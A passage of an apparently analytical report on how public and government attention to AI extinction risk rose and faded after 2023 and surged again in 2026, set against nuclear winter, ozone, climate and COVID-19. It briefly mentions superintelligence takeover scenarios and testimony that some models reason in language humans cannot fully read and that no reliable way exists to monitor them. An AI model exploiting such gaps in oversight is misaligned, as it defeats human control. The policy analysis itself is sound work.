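Governments had prepared too, mostly for problems less severe than extinction. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. The principles call for AI systems that are secure, fair and open to scrutiny. The pause letter cites them as an example of "ample legal precedent", which overstates their force because they are not legally binding.

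The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by how they would be used. It would have banned the riskiest uses and set strict requirements for others, such as selecting job applicants. This approach suited systems built for one purpose much better than a chatbot with many uses. European governments had noticed this problem before the surge. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a version that covered general-purpose systems. That was too soon for ChatGPT to have influenced it much.

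In the United States, Congress passed a law at the end of 2020 that required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write a guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST published the voluntary guide in January 2023. Like the European draft, it dealt mainly with ordinary products.

In Kingdon's terms, the available solutions did not match the problem that the researchers had publicized. The extinction statement contained no solutions. The pause letter contained many, but few were developed enough for a government to adopt within months. Britain and the United States chose measures they could carry out quickly, namely a conference, an expert team and an executive order.

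### The institutions and their present state

| Institution | New in 2023? | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI summits | Yes | None | Survive, with less emphasis on safety |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Yes | No power over companies | Survives as the AI Security Institute, with a narrower purpose |
| US AI Safety Institute | Yes | Voluntary agreements only | Survives under its third name, with a changed purpose |
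| US executive order on AI | Yes | Bound federal agencies and required reports from some developers | Ended in January 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | None | Survives; second full report published in February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No; others had proposed similar panels since 2018 | None, only advises | Active; set up in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | No; draft from April 2021 | Binding on companies | In force, with some duties still to come |

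Only the measure that governments had planned before the surge still binds companies. Governments could set up the entirely new institutions quickly largely because they didn't have to pass a law. For the same reason, ministers could rename, redirect or abolish these institutions without asking a parliament.

### The summits

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley recognising that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to explain publicly how they would recognise and handle severe risks. Outsiders could judge the companies against these promises, but no regulator could enforce them.

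The summits then broadened beyond safety. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefits. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. India followed with an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Safety became a smaller part of the meetings as they grew, so counting the meetings alone would overstate the strength of the Bletchley initiative.

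### Two safety institutes and three new names

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks.

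eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. But Kyle insisted that the work would stay the same, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

Each side is partly right. In 2023 the government had wanted the institute to study everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control, so removing bias was a real cut. But the government did not drop the risk of losing control. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, it still warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The renamed institute ended up with roughly the priorities that critics of the extinction warnings had feared, though the government, which was keen on economic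 growth, may have had its own reasons for choosing them.

The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought AI had a branding problem (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a term Bostrom had used as the title of his 2014 book warning about AI.

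According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests systems for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and opposes foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. A presentation by NIST (2026) put the spread of American AI first among the centre's priorities, along with competition with China and security. The signatories of the extinction statement seem unlikely to have asked for these priorities, although their own list would certainly have included weapons and hacking.

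Technical work has continued under all three names. In 2026 the centre reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their systems before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST also lists joint work with the British institute and evaluations of several Chinese models.

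ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that in November 2026 the US AI safety centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. NIST is, however, accepting comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. But an evaluator that depends on the White House may find it awkward to publish results the White House dislikes.

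A law could give the centre more protection, and in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in statute and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Trump has created a separate "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force belongs to a later round of attention to AI and is little evidence of what the 2023 surge achieved.

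The two institutes also helped start an international network in November 2024. It has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. The network has dropped "safety" from its name too, and the name now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

In both countries officials still test powerful models for some of the dangers that people feared in 2023, which no government did on this scale before the surge. The renaming could suggest that interest in safety faded, as Downs would predict, but useful work can outlast a name, as it did with the American Office of Economic Opportunity. Neither institute has gained the power to make a company submit to a test or to stop a release.

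### The executive order and the AI Act

Biden's executive order was the strongest American response. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, and it gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. The reporting requirement ended because it had no other legal basis, while the safety institute survived for the time being because the order had not created it.

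Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order, and his party's platform called it a hindrance to innovation, so public boredom is a poor explanation for its repeal. As with WHO, the government was still paying attention to the subject but disagreed with what its predecessor had done about it. An executive order was attractive in 2023 because it could be issued quickly, but a later president can revoke one just as quickly.

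The European law took longer and has lasted better. The surge of attention came during the negotiations, much as the discovery of the ozone hole did, and seems to have affected the law's terms more than its timetable. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of large general-purpose models. The final deal that December included extra duties for developers of models that could pose a "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Parliament approved the law in March 2024, and it took effect that August. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

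Europe would very probably have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT. The Commission had published a draft, governments had agreed their position, and Parliament was already working on its own. Without ChatGPT, though, the Act would probably have imposed less on companies like OpenAI. In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy were still arguing for a voluntary code instead of binding rules for the most capable models, despite the attention to AI. They mostly lost, but the final rules were lighter than Parliament had wanted.

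### Two scientific panels

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, led by Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report does for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate change. About 30 countries nominate advisers, but governments don't approve the text line by line. This lets the writers work faster but leaves governments less committed to the result. The British government cited the 2025 report in Parliament to explain why the AI Security Institute was necessary.

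The idea of copying the IPCC was older than the surge. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in December 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, a much looser arrangement than the original name suggested. The United Nations took up the idea after ChatGPT's release. An advisory group recommended a scientific panel in 2024, and the General Assembly set one up in August 2025, with 40 members and a yearly report. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

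## How long attention lasted

When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel in February 2026, much of the public seemed to have lost interest in the danger. People had begun using AI for work and school and had "stopped talking about the end of the world", according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026). Six months later, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views.

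Downs expected interest to fade like this, with occasional revivals. To test his view, we need to know how quickly attention fell after each of the five surges and whether it returned to its earlier level. The answer depends heavily on what we count, and nobody seems to have published a yearly count of news stories about nuclear winter.

### What the measures miss

The most common measure of attention is the number of news articles on a subject. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses an unusually careful version. The researchers collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers labelled each paragraph, and the researchers calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI, so that growth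 in the newspaper's output wouldn't look like growth in interest. By this measure, discussion of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and began a steep rise in late 2009.

Fears of losing control of AI came up only 231 times in those thirty years, fewer than eight times a year. Such figures depend on how many workers have to agree on a label. When Fast and Horvitz checked the labels for military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs flagged by at least one worker were false alarms. Requiring two workers to agree removed the false alarms but lost 41 per cent of the genuine mentions.

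Online news is harder to count. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found 921,057 links to AI articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Keeping only established news sites reduced this to 178,172. They could download only 31,252 of those articles because the rest had disappeared or required payment or registration.

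Search data measure what people choose to look up, so they come closer to measuring curiosity. But people may stop searching because they have learned what they wanted to know, and the figures sometimes change for no obvious reason. According to the online discussion *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation, but its dates don't quite fit. Public curiosity rarely stops overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's methods seem at least as likely.

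People answer poll questions about subjects they may hardly ever think about. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Among those who thought extinction was likely, fewer than one in ten put AI in their top two.

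Polls are also hard to compare over time unless the pollster keeps asking the same question. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. In the two recurring surveys it follows, YouGov asks about robots' intelligence and about losing jobs to automation, not about fear of a catastrophe.

Speeches, bills and hearings in a legislature show what politicians are attending to, but a few determined members can produce a lot of them without the public noticing. Hansen's testimony in 1986 and 1987 would count as attention to climate change by this measure, although newspapers almost ignored it.

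None of these measures allows a direct comparison of 1983 with 2023. Nobody could search the web in 1983, and printed newspapers had limited space, while a news site can publish as many stories as its staff can write. A thousand articles in 2023 may therefore be a much smaller share of the news than a thousand in 1983. The best remedy would be to calculate the share of one newspaper's articles on each of the five risks from 1980 to the present. Until someone does that, it is safer to compare how fast attention to each risk fell from its peak than to compare the peaks.

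### A simple rule

One simple rule is that a surge ends in the first month or year when the count falls below half its peak. Comparing the level where the count then settles with the level before the surge indicates how much attention lasted. Half is an arbitrary threshold, but using it every time avoids choosing a different one for each case.

An early peak is easy to mistake for the main one. Baidu's search index for the new coronavirus jumped on 31 December 2019 and fell by three-quarters the next day. Someone applying the rule to daily figures on 1 January would have declared the surge over, but a far higher peak came three weeks later.

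Counting uses of a new term can exaggerate how long attention lasted. Hardly anyone used the phrase "nuclear winter" before 1983, so the count starts near zero and any later mention looks like a lasting gain. Counting mentions of the subject, whatever the wording, is better. Even by that measure, earlier attention was low. According to the American Institute of Physics, the public scarcely noticed the few scientists who warned in the 1960s that nuclear war might change the climate.

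Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports one of the few yearly survey series that cover the AI surge and start before it. Pew asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

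The share first peaked at 52 per cent in 2023 and never fell below half of that, 26 per cent. But it was already above 26 per cent in 2021, so the rule could not have detected an end even if concern had returned to its 2021 level.

For polls, it makes more sense to measure how long it takes for half the rise to disappear. Concern averaged 37.5 per cent in 2021 and 2022 and then rose by 14.5 points, so half the rise would have gone if the share had dropped below about 45 per cent. The share never fell that low. It averaged 51 per cent from 2024 to 2026, so more than nine-tenths of the rise had lasted.

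That looks like strong evidence against the fading view, but polling about extinction gives a different result. In 2023, 46 per cent of American adult citizens told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure for American adults was 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. This means that concern lost more than half of its rise in under two years only if more than 26 per cent of people were already concerned before ChatGPT. YouGov's 2023 poll was taken after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't provide that earlier figure.

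Google searches suggest a much shorter surge. Searches about existential risk from AI jumped in the spring of 2023 and had dropped back by the end of the year. The surge therefore lasted months, perhaps two years, or at least three years, depending on the measure.

### Nuclear winter

Reason wrote in 1985 of "scores of newspaper reports, magazine articles, and TV-show segments", about as close as anyone came to a count of the coverage. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the scientific and policy literature through 2020 but deliberately left out newspapers.

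Coverage had clearly dropped by May 1989, when The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* described a theory that had made front pages around the world "before eventually fading from public view". The count had probably fallen below half its peak within five and a half years, possibly much sooner. This estimate can't be more exact because it rests on one journalist's description.

Research on nuclear winter outlasted the news coverage, but Scouras and colleagues write that it "had all but died" by the end of the Cold War in 1991. It revived in 2007, when scientists began modelling a smaller nuclear war between India and Pakistan, though they found that political interest stayed low.

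They think interest waned mainly because the Cold War ended. They also blame impractical remedies, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that were hard to resolve. The end of the Cold War explains the loss of official interest well, but it explains the decline in news coverage less well, because *The Scientist*'s article appeared six months before the Berlin Wall fell. However, relations between the superpowers were already improving by then, and Powell found that Americans' fear that nuclear war was likely had peaked in 1982, so reporters may have had a less anxious audience.

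### Ozone and climate

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied American mass media coverage of several global hazards, including climate change, ozone depletion, rainforest loss and species extinction. Coverage was prominent from 1987 to 1990, then fell. It didn't recover much between 1992 and 1996, even though global warming was getting worse and, for most of that period, the White House was supposedly sympathetic to environmental concerns.

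High coverage therefore lasted for about four years, much longer than the hot summer of 1988. In those years, governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone and agreed in London to phase out CFCs. The UN climate convention came in June 1992, after Mazur's period of weak coverage had begun. Governments evidently could finish negotiating the convention without peak coverage, though they might have accepted stronger terms if coverage had stayed at its peak.

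Grouping the hazards together makes it hard to tell when attention to each one declined. Attention to ozone and climate probably diverged later, given that Howland counted much more coverage of climate.

Climate change has come back into the news several times. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* raised its profile in 2006, but in October 2011 a *New York Times* headline read "Where did global warming go?" In *Global Warming in the Fickle News*, Mazur (2019) judged that public concern and coverage were high again, at least on the political left. He found that both had risen and fallen since 1988 while the warming itself continued. By the half-peak rule, the 1988 surge was over by the mid-1990s, but that did not mean the public had lost interest for good.

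### COVID-19

The rise of attention to COVID-19 is the best documented of the five, with a 55-fold increase in Ng and Tan's news count, but its decline is harder to measure. The search studies by Hou, Husain, Bento and their colleagues all came out in 2020, too early to show when interest permanently halved.

Even the short-term results depend on the search term. In the United States, the extra searches for hand sanitiser lasted longer than the extra searches for "coronavirus". People may have stopped looking for news about the virus because they had moved on to protecting themselves from it.

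News coverage of COVID-19 followed the growth in new cases, so attention probably also rose and fell with later waves of infection. If so, a fall in coverage might have meant only that fewer people were catching the disease.

### Whether people got bored

Downs predicted that interest would fade while the problem remained largely unsolved, so in the other cases too, a drop in coverage supports his prediction only if the danger had not shrunk by a similar amount.

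COVID-19 is a poor test, since vaccines and immunity made the disease less deadly over time. The ozone hole is only a slightly better test. By the time coverage fell after 1990, governments had agreed to eliminate the main chemicals responsible, so there was less reason for alarm, although the hole remained. Nuclear winter is a mixed case, because the superpowers kept enough warheads to cause one but looked less likely to use them.

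Climate change provides the clearest support for Downs, because coverage fell even as emissions continued and the planet warmed. But it also fits Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete for limited attention, because none of these counts shows whether readers had grown tired of the subject or editors had found something newer. The later revivals suggest that people could regain interest quite easily.

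The five cases give little support to the idea that visible harm makes attention last longer. Visible harm did help attention to COVID-19 spread once the disease was nearby, but the figures for the decline in attention, which are needed to compare COVID-19 with nuclear winter, are missing.

### AI between the surges

News coverage of AI grew so much after ChatGPT's release that almost any related topic would have received more space, as Ryazanov and colleagues point out. The number of stories about extinction could therefore have risen even as their share of AI news fell, so whether attention appeared to grow or fade would depend on which measure was used.

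Some evidence suggests that few people ever followed the extinction debate closely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. This can be consistent with the jump in searches in 2023, because interest can multiply and still be small compared with interest in more popular subjects. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked a chatbot to a teenager's suicide.

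Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to hold the public's attention. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or study its governance, and they were recommending a strategy, but the result fits the low search figures.

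Nuclear war is hard for this theory to explain, since *The Day After* drew an enormous audience. Its proponents reply that in 1983 many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so nuclear war wasn't remote from their experience. That is reasonable, but it means that the subject of death isn't enough by itself to make people turn away.

Opinion polls suggest a dip in the middle of the period, followed by a recovery.

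| Poll question | 2023 | In between | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 50% in 2025 | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% (liberals 42%, conservatives 45%) | 36% in late 2024 | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

Gallup (2026) found that the recovery was especially large among young adults. YouGov (2025) also reported that concern about extinction had risen since March of that year, well before the events of autumn 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the political split emerged after 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, and that only liberals have become more concerned since.

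### The rise in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the headline of its *AI Safety Newsletter* of 15 September (AISN #81) that the resignation had propelled AI risk "into the Public Eye".

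Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with two earlier posts about similar resignations. Jan Leike's, about leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, about leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's drew far more, though views are a crude measure. Lichtenberg at one point treats its 100 million views as separate accounts, but the same person can see a post several times.

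Politicians also responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed banning superintelligence. A poll soon afterwards found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The difference between this figure and the 27 per cent in Jain's poll doesn't show a sudden change of opinion, because people can see a moderate risk of something they don't think is likely.

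Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Several trackers found that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September, 77 per cent of respondents in one survey were worried about electricity prices. Hansen's warning had likewise spread during a drought, which gave people another reason to listen.

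He also considers a less flattering explanation, an "availability cascade". This is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start with a small accident, such as which accounts share a post first.

Anger about data centres can't be the whole explanation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. Most Americans already opposed data centres by then, yet by Lichtenberg's account the letter produced no comparable political response. Coxon's post was more personal and easier to share than the letter, and Hubinger's support made it more alarming, but luck may also have contributed.

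Whether this was a second surge or a continuation of the first depends on what people were paying attention to. Pew's figures show that general concern about AI never faded, and opinion was already shifting before Coxon resigned. The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes people who had privately feared extinction beginning to admit it, and says that his post greatly accelerated this.

Attention to extinction in particular did fade, however. Searches fell back in 2023, YouGov's figure dropped ten points, and even in February 2026 a resignation over safety reached a fairly small audience. The sudden rise that September is therefore better described as a second surge of attention to catastrophic risk than as part of a single three-year wave. It came during a longer period of interest in AI that began with ChatGPT, and it resembles the returns of attention to climate change.

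It is too early to say how long the second surge will last. In October and November the Center for AI Safety's newsletter was still reporting official activity, including an agreement between six AI companies and the White House. It also reported that the midterm elections favoured candidates who supported regulating AI. But a newsletter about AI safety would cover such events whether or not the public was interested. Applying the half-peak rule requires monthly counts of news stories or searches that continue well into 2027. If those counts show that the 2026 peak was many times higher than the 2023 peak, the first surge may look like the small rise on Baidu on 31 December 2019, which people at the time could easily have mistaken for the main surge.

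## How AI in 2023 differed from the earlier cases

Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that people have compared AI to fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and nuclear fission, among other things. With so many comparisons available, people can easily pick one that supports a conclusion they have already reached. A sceptic could go further and say that the four earlier surges reveal almost nothing about AI, because nobody can measure the danger, experts disagree about whether it exists, the companies that make AI joined in the warnings, and the public likes the product.

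Most of these differences are real, but several also exist among the earlier cases, so comparing those cases can show how much the differences matter. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, adds that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because we can learn from why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Which danger AI resembles

The extinction statement of May 2023 ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They thought the comparison with nuclear war encouraged the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous. In their view, AI disrupts systems that societies depend on, for example by spreading disinformation, and the effects cascade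 in ways that are hard to predict.

Nuclear winter would do its damage indirectly, but it would start with a war, and the cold would arrive within weeks. Disinformation has no such starting point. A catastrophe caused by it would be closer to the "accumulative" kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies and governments until they pass a critical threshold. The paper contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The extinction statement did not specify which kind its signatories feared. Nuclear winter is also a discouraging model for anyone who wants governments to act, because the surge of attention to it left no permanent institution.

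David Moschella, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, preferred to compare AI with climate change. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, he pointed out that people use both AI and fossil fuels widely and benefit greatly from them. He also thought the risks of both build up over time. He therefore expected warnings, scientific panels and summits to bring gradual change, as he thought they had for climate, and he considered this the best way forward.

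The similarity in use and benefits is hard to dispute. But Moschella's conclusion depends on the danger being slow, and he supported that mainly by asserting that AI would not surpass human intelligence for a very long time, if ever. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told US senators in September 2026 that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Even if he is wrong by several years, decades of panels and summits would be too slow. The climate response is also an odd model to recommend, because emissions kept rising for decades after 1988.

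### Nothing agreed to measure

Ozone scientists measured the thickness of the ozone layer, climate scientists measured temperatures, and health officials counted COVID-19 cases and deaths. There is no agreed figure for how close AI is to causing a catastrophe.

That has not stopped people from paying attention. Americans gave up CFC sprays in the 1970s before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and nuclear winter made news around the world based on a calculation. But good measurements don't guarantee action. The environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, in *CALLING THE ODDS ON DOOMSDAY*, complains that figures on warming seem to have had "zero impact" on political leaders. He exaggerates, since they have signed treaties, but he is right that the figures were not enough.

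A measurable quantity matters more once governments start writing rules. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, which officials could check against production and trade figures, rather than setting a target for the ozone layer itself. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Several works that Hatz reviewed propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

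Chips are harder to detect than uranium, though, because they aren't radioactive. Once someone releases a trained model, other people can copy it without owning the chips that trained it. Governments can therefore count chips, but the count is a less reliable guide to the danger than CFC production was.

### Experts who disagree

Tim Miller, a professor who co-directed a centre for AI ethics in Melbourne, told Information Age (2023) that it was ridiculous to treat AI like climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He said that pandemics had happened and nuclear weapons existed, while an AI takeover was speculative. The 1974 warning about CFCs was also speculative, so by that standard people should have ignored it too. Simon Goldstein, a researcher who had signed the extinction statement, replied that the biggest difference was that AI was completely unregulated. This doesn't answer Miller's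 objection, because a lack of regulation doesn't show that a danger is real.

James Lewis took a harder line in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He called AI the latest in a series of panics that had all proved wrong, such as the fear of worldwide famine. His list leaves out the ozone hole but includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, which he considers refuted because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. Countries reported roughly that many deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in the first two years alone. The forecast may have been too high, but a pandemic did arrive within months, so this is a poor example of a false alarm.

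Experts disagreed in the earlier cases too, so institutions can evidently begin without a consensus. Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone beyond the evidence in 1988, and American officials supported the IPCC partly because they could not agree on the science. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before a scientific panel had settled what was causing the ozone hole.

The disagreement over AI is harder to resolve, however. More research can narrow a dispute about how much smoke a burning city produces, but it will do less to settle whether governments should worry more about biased software or human extinction, because the answer depends partly on values.

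### Companies that joined the warning

Most CFC makers and fossil fuel companies fought the scientists who warned about their products, while the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. Miller, like Bender, suspected a commercial motive for signing. An industry that admits the danger might still be easier for governments to regulate, whatever its motive.

DuPont's support mattered because the company eventually promised to stop making CFCs, whereas the executives who signed the extinction statement did not commit their companies to anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to several new Super PACs (American groups that raise money to influence elections) that aim to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI.

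Susan Solomon, a chemist who went to Antarctica to investigate the ozone hole, compared the chemical and AI industries in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. She thought the chemical companies gave up CFCs because they saw no great advantage in keeping them, while AI companies are thinking about enormous sums of money. If so, AI companies may resist binding limits more strongly than CFC makers did, even though they dispute the warnings less.

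### A product people already use

AI is not unusual in this respect, because people were also using spray cans and petrol when they learned of the risks. Americans bought 2.9 billion spray cans in 1973. Their habits gave them an easy way to act, by switching to stick deodorants, and Solomon doubts that anything would have happened without that switch. (She says that spray cans accounted for 75 per cent of CFC use when the ozone hole appeared. UNEP's figure for the late 1980s is about a quarter, so hers fits the early 1970s better.)

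An AI boycott would be harder to organise. People can cancel a chatbot subscription, but they know of no safer product that is equally useful, and companies and governments buy AI too. People who depend on AI at work may also oppose limits on it, much as the motorists Downs described disliked smog but wanted to keep their cars. Moschella's comparison with fossil fuels is apt in this respect.

### Benefits and rivalry between states

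Senators disagreed about China at the September hearing. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. His doubt is reasonable for AI in public use, but China could restrict public use and still build powerful systems for its army.

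Rival countries can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 missile treaty during the Cold War, and American and European negotiators reached a deal on CFCs while each side was protecting its own manufacturers. Solomon adds that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping personally discussed the 2016 Kigali Amendment, when their countries were already competitors.

The early nuclear age is a less encouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.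 An AI agreement proposed by the leading country could easily meet the same objection.

The expected benefits of AI also make restraint harder. Many governments believe that a country's wealth and military strength depend on AI, whereas few people thought this about CFCs, though they were convenient. Fossil fuels are the only earlier product of comparable economic importance, and governments have not agreed to limit them as strictly as the ozone treaty limits CFCs.

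### No ready substitute

Accounts differ on whether CFC makers had substitutes before they accepted a treaty. An essay on an online forum, *the success and failure of the montreal protocol*, claims that DuPont changed its mind only after substitutes had been found. The blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says DuPont announced workable substitutes shortly after the signing, and Solomon calls it an "urban myth" that the companies had them ready. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because by 1987 experts knew enough about the alternatives to estimate their cost, but companies still had to develop them for sale.

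Governments can also demand a technology before it exists. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut certain pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent. The companies said this was impossible, but they met the target a little after the legal deadline. According to Solomon, a General Motors engineer privately told a congressional aide that the company could build a clean car if the government required it to.

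It is less clear what could substitute for dangerous AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes concentrating the most advanced AI research in a single international body and banning it elsewhere. It cites the replacement of CFCs as a precedent and says the ban would not hinder most current AI development. In effect, weaker AI would replace stronger AI, but it could not do everything stronger AI can, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold.

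A closer equivalent would be AI that is just as capable but that people can reliably control. Researchers don't yet know how to build it. Success would also be harder to check than it was for carmakers in 1970, who could test a car's exhaust. Hobbhahn told the senators that some models already reason partly in language that humans can't fully understand, and that there is no reliable technical solution for monitoring them.

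### Whether warnings of extinction mobilise people

If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that talk of extinction puts people off, attention to AI may produce less public pressure than the ozone hole did. In their message test, each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four short messages from a set of 18. This is a good way to rank messages, but some theme had to come last, even if every message moved people. No one checked whether the respondents later signed a petition or contacted a politician.

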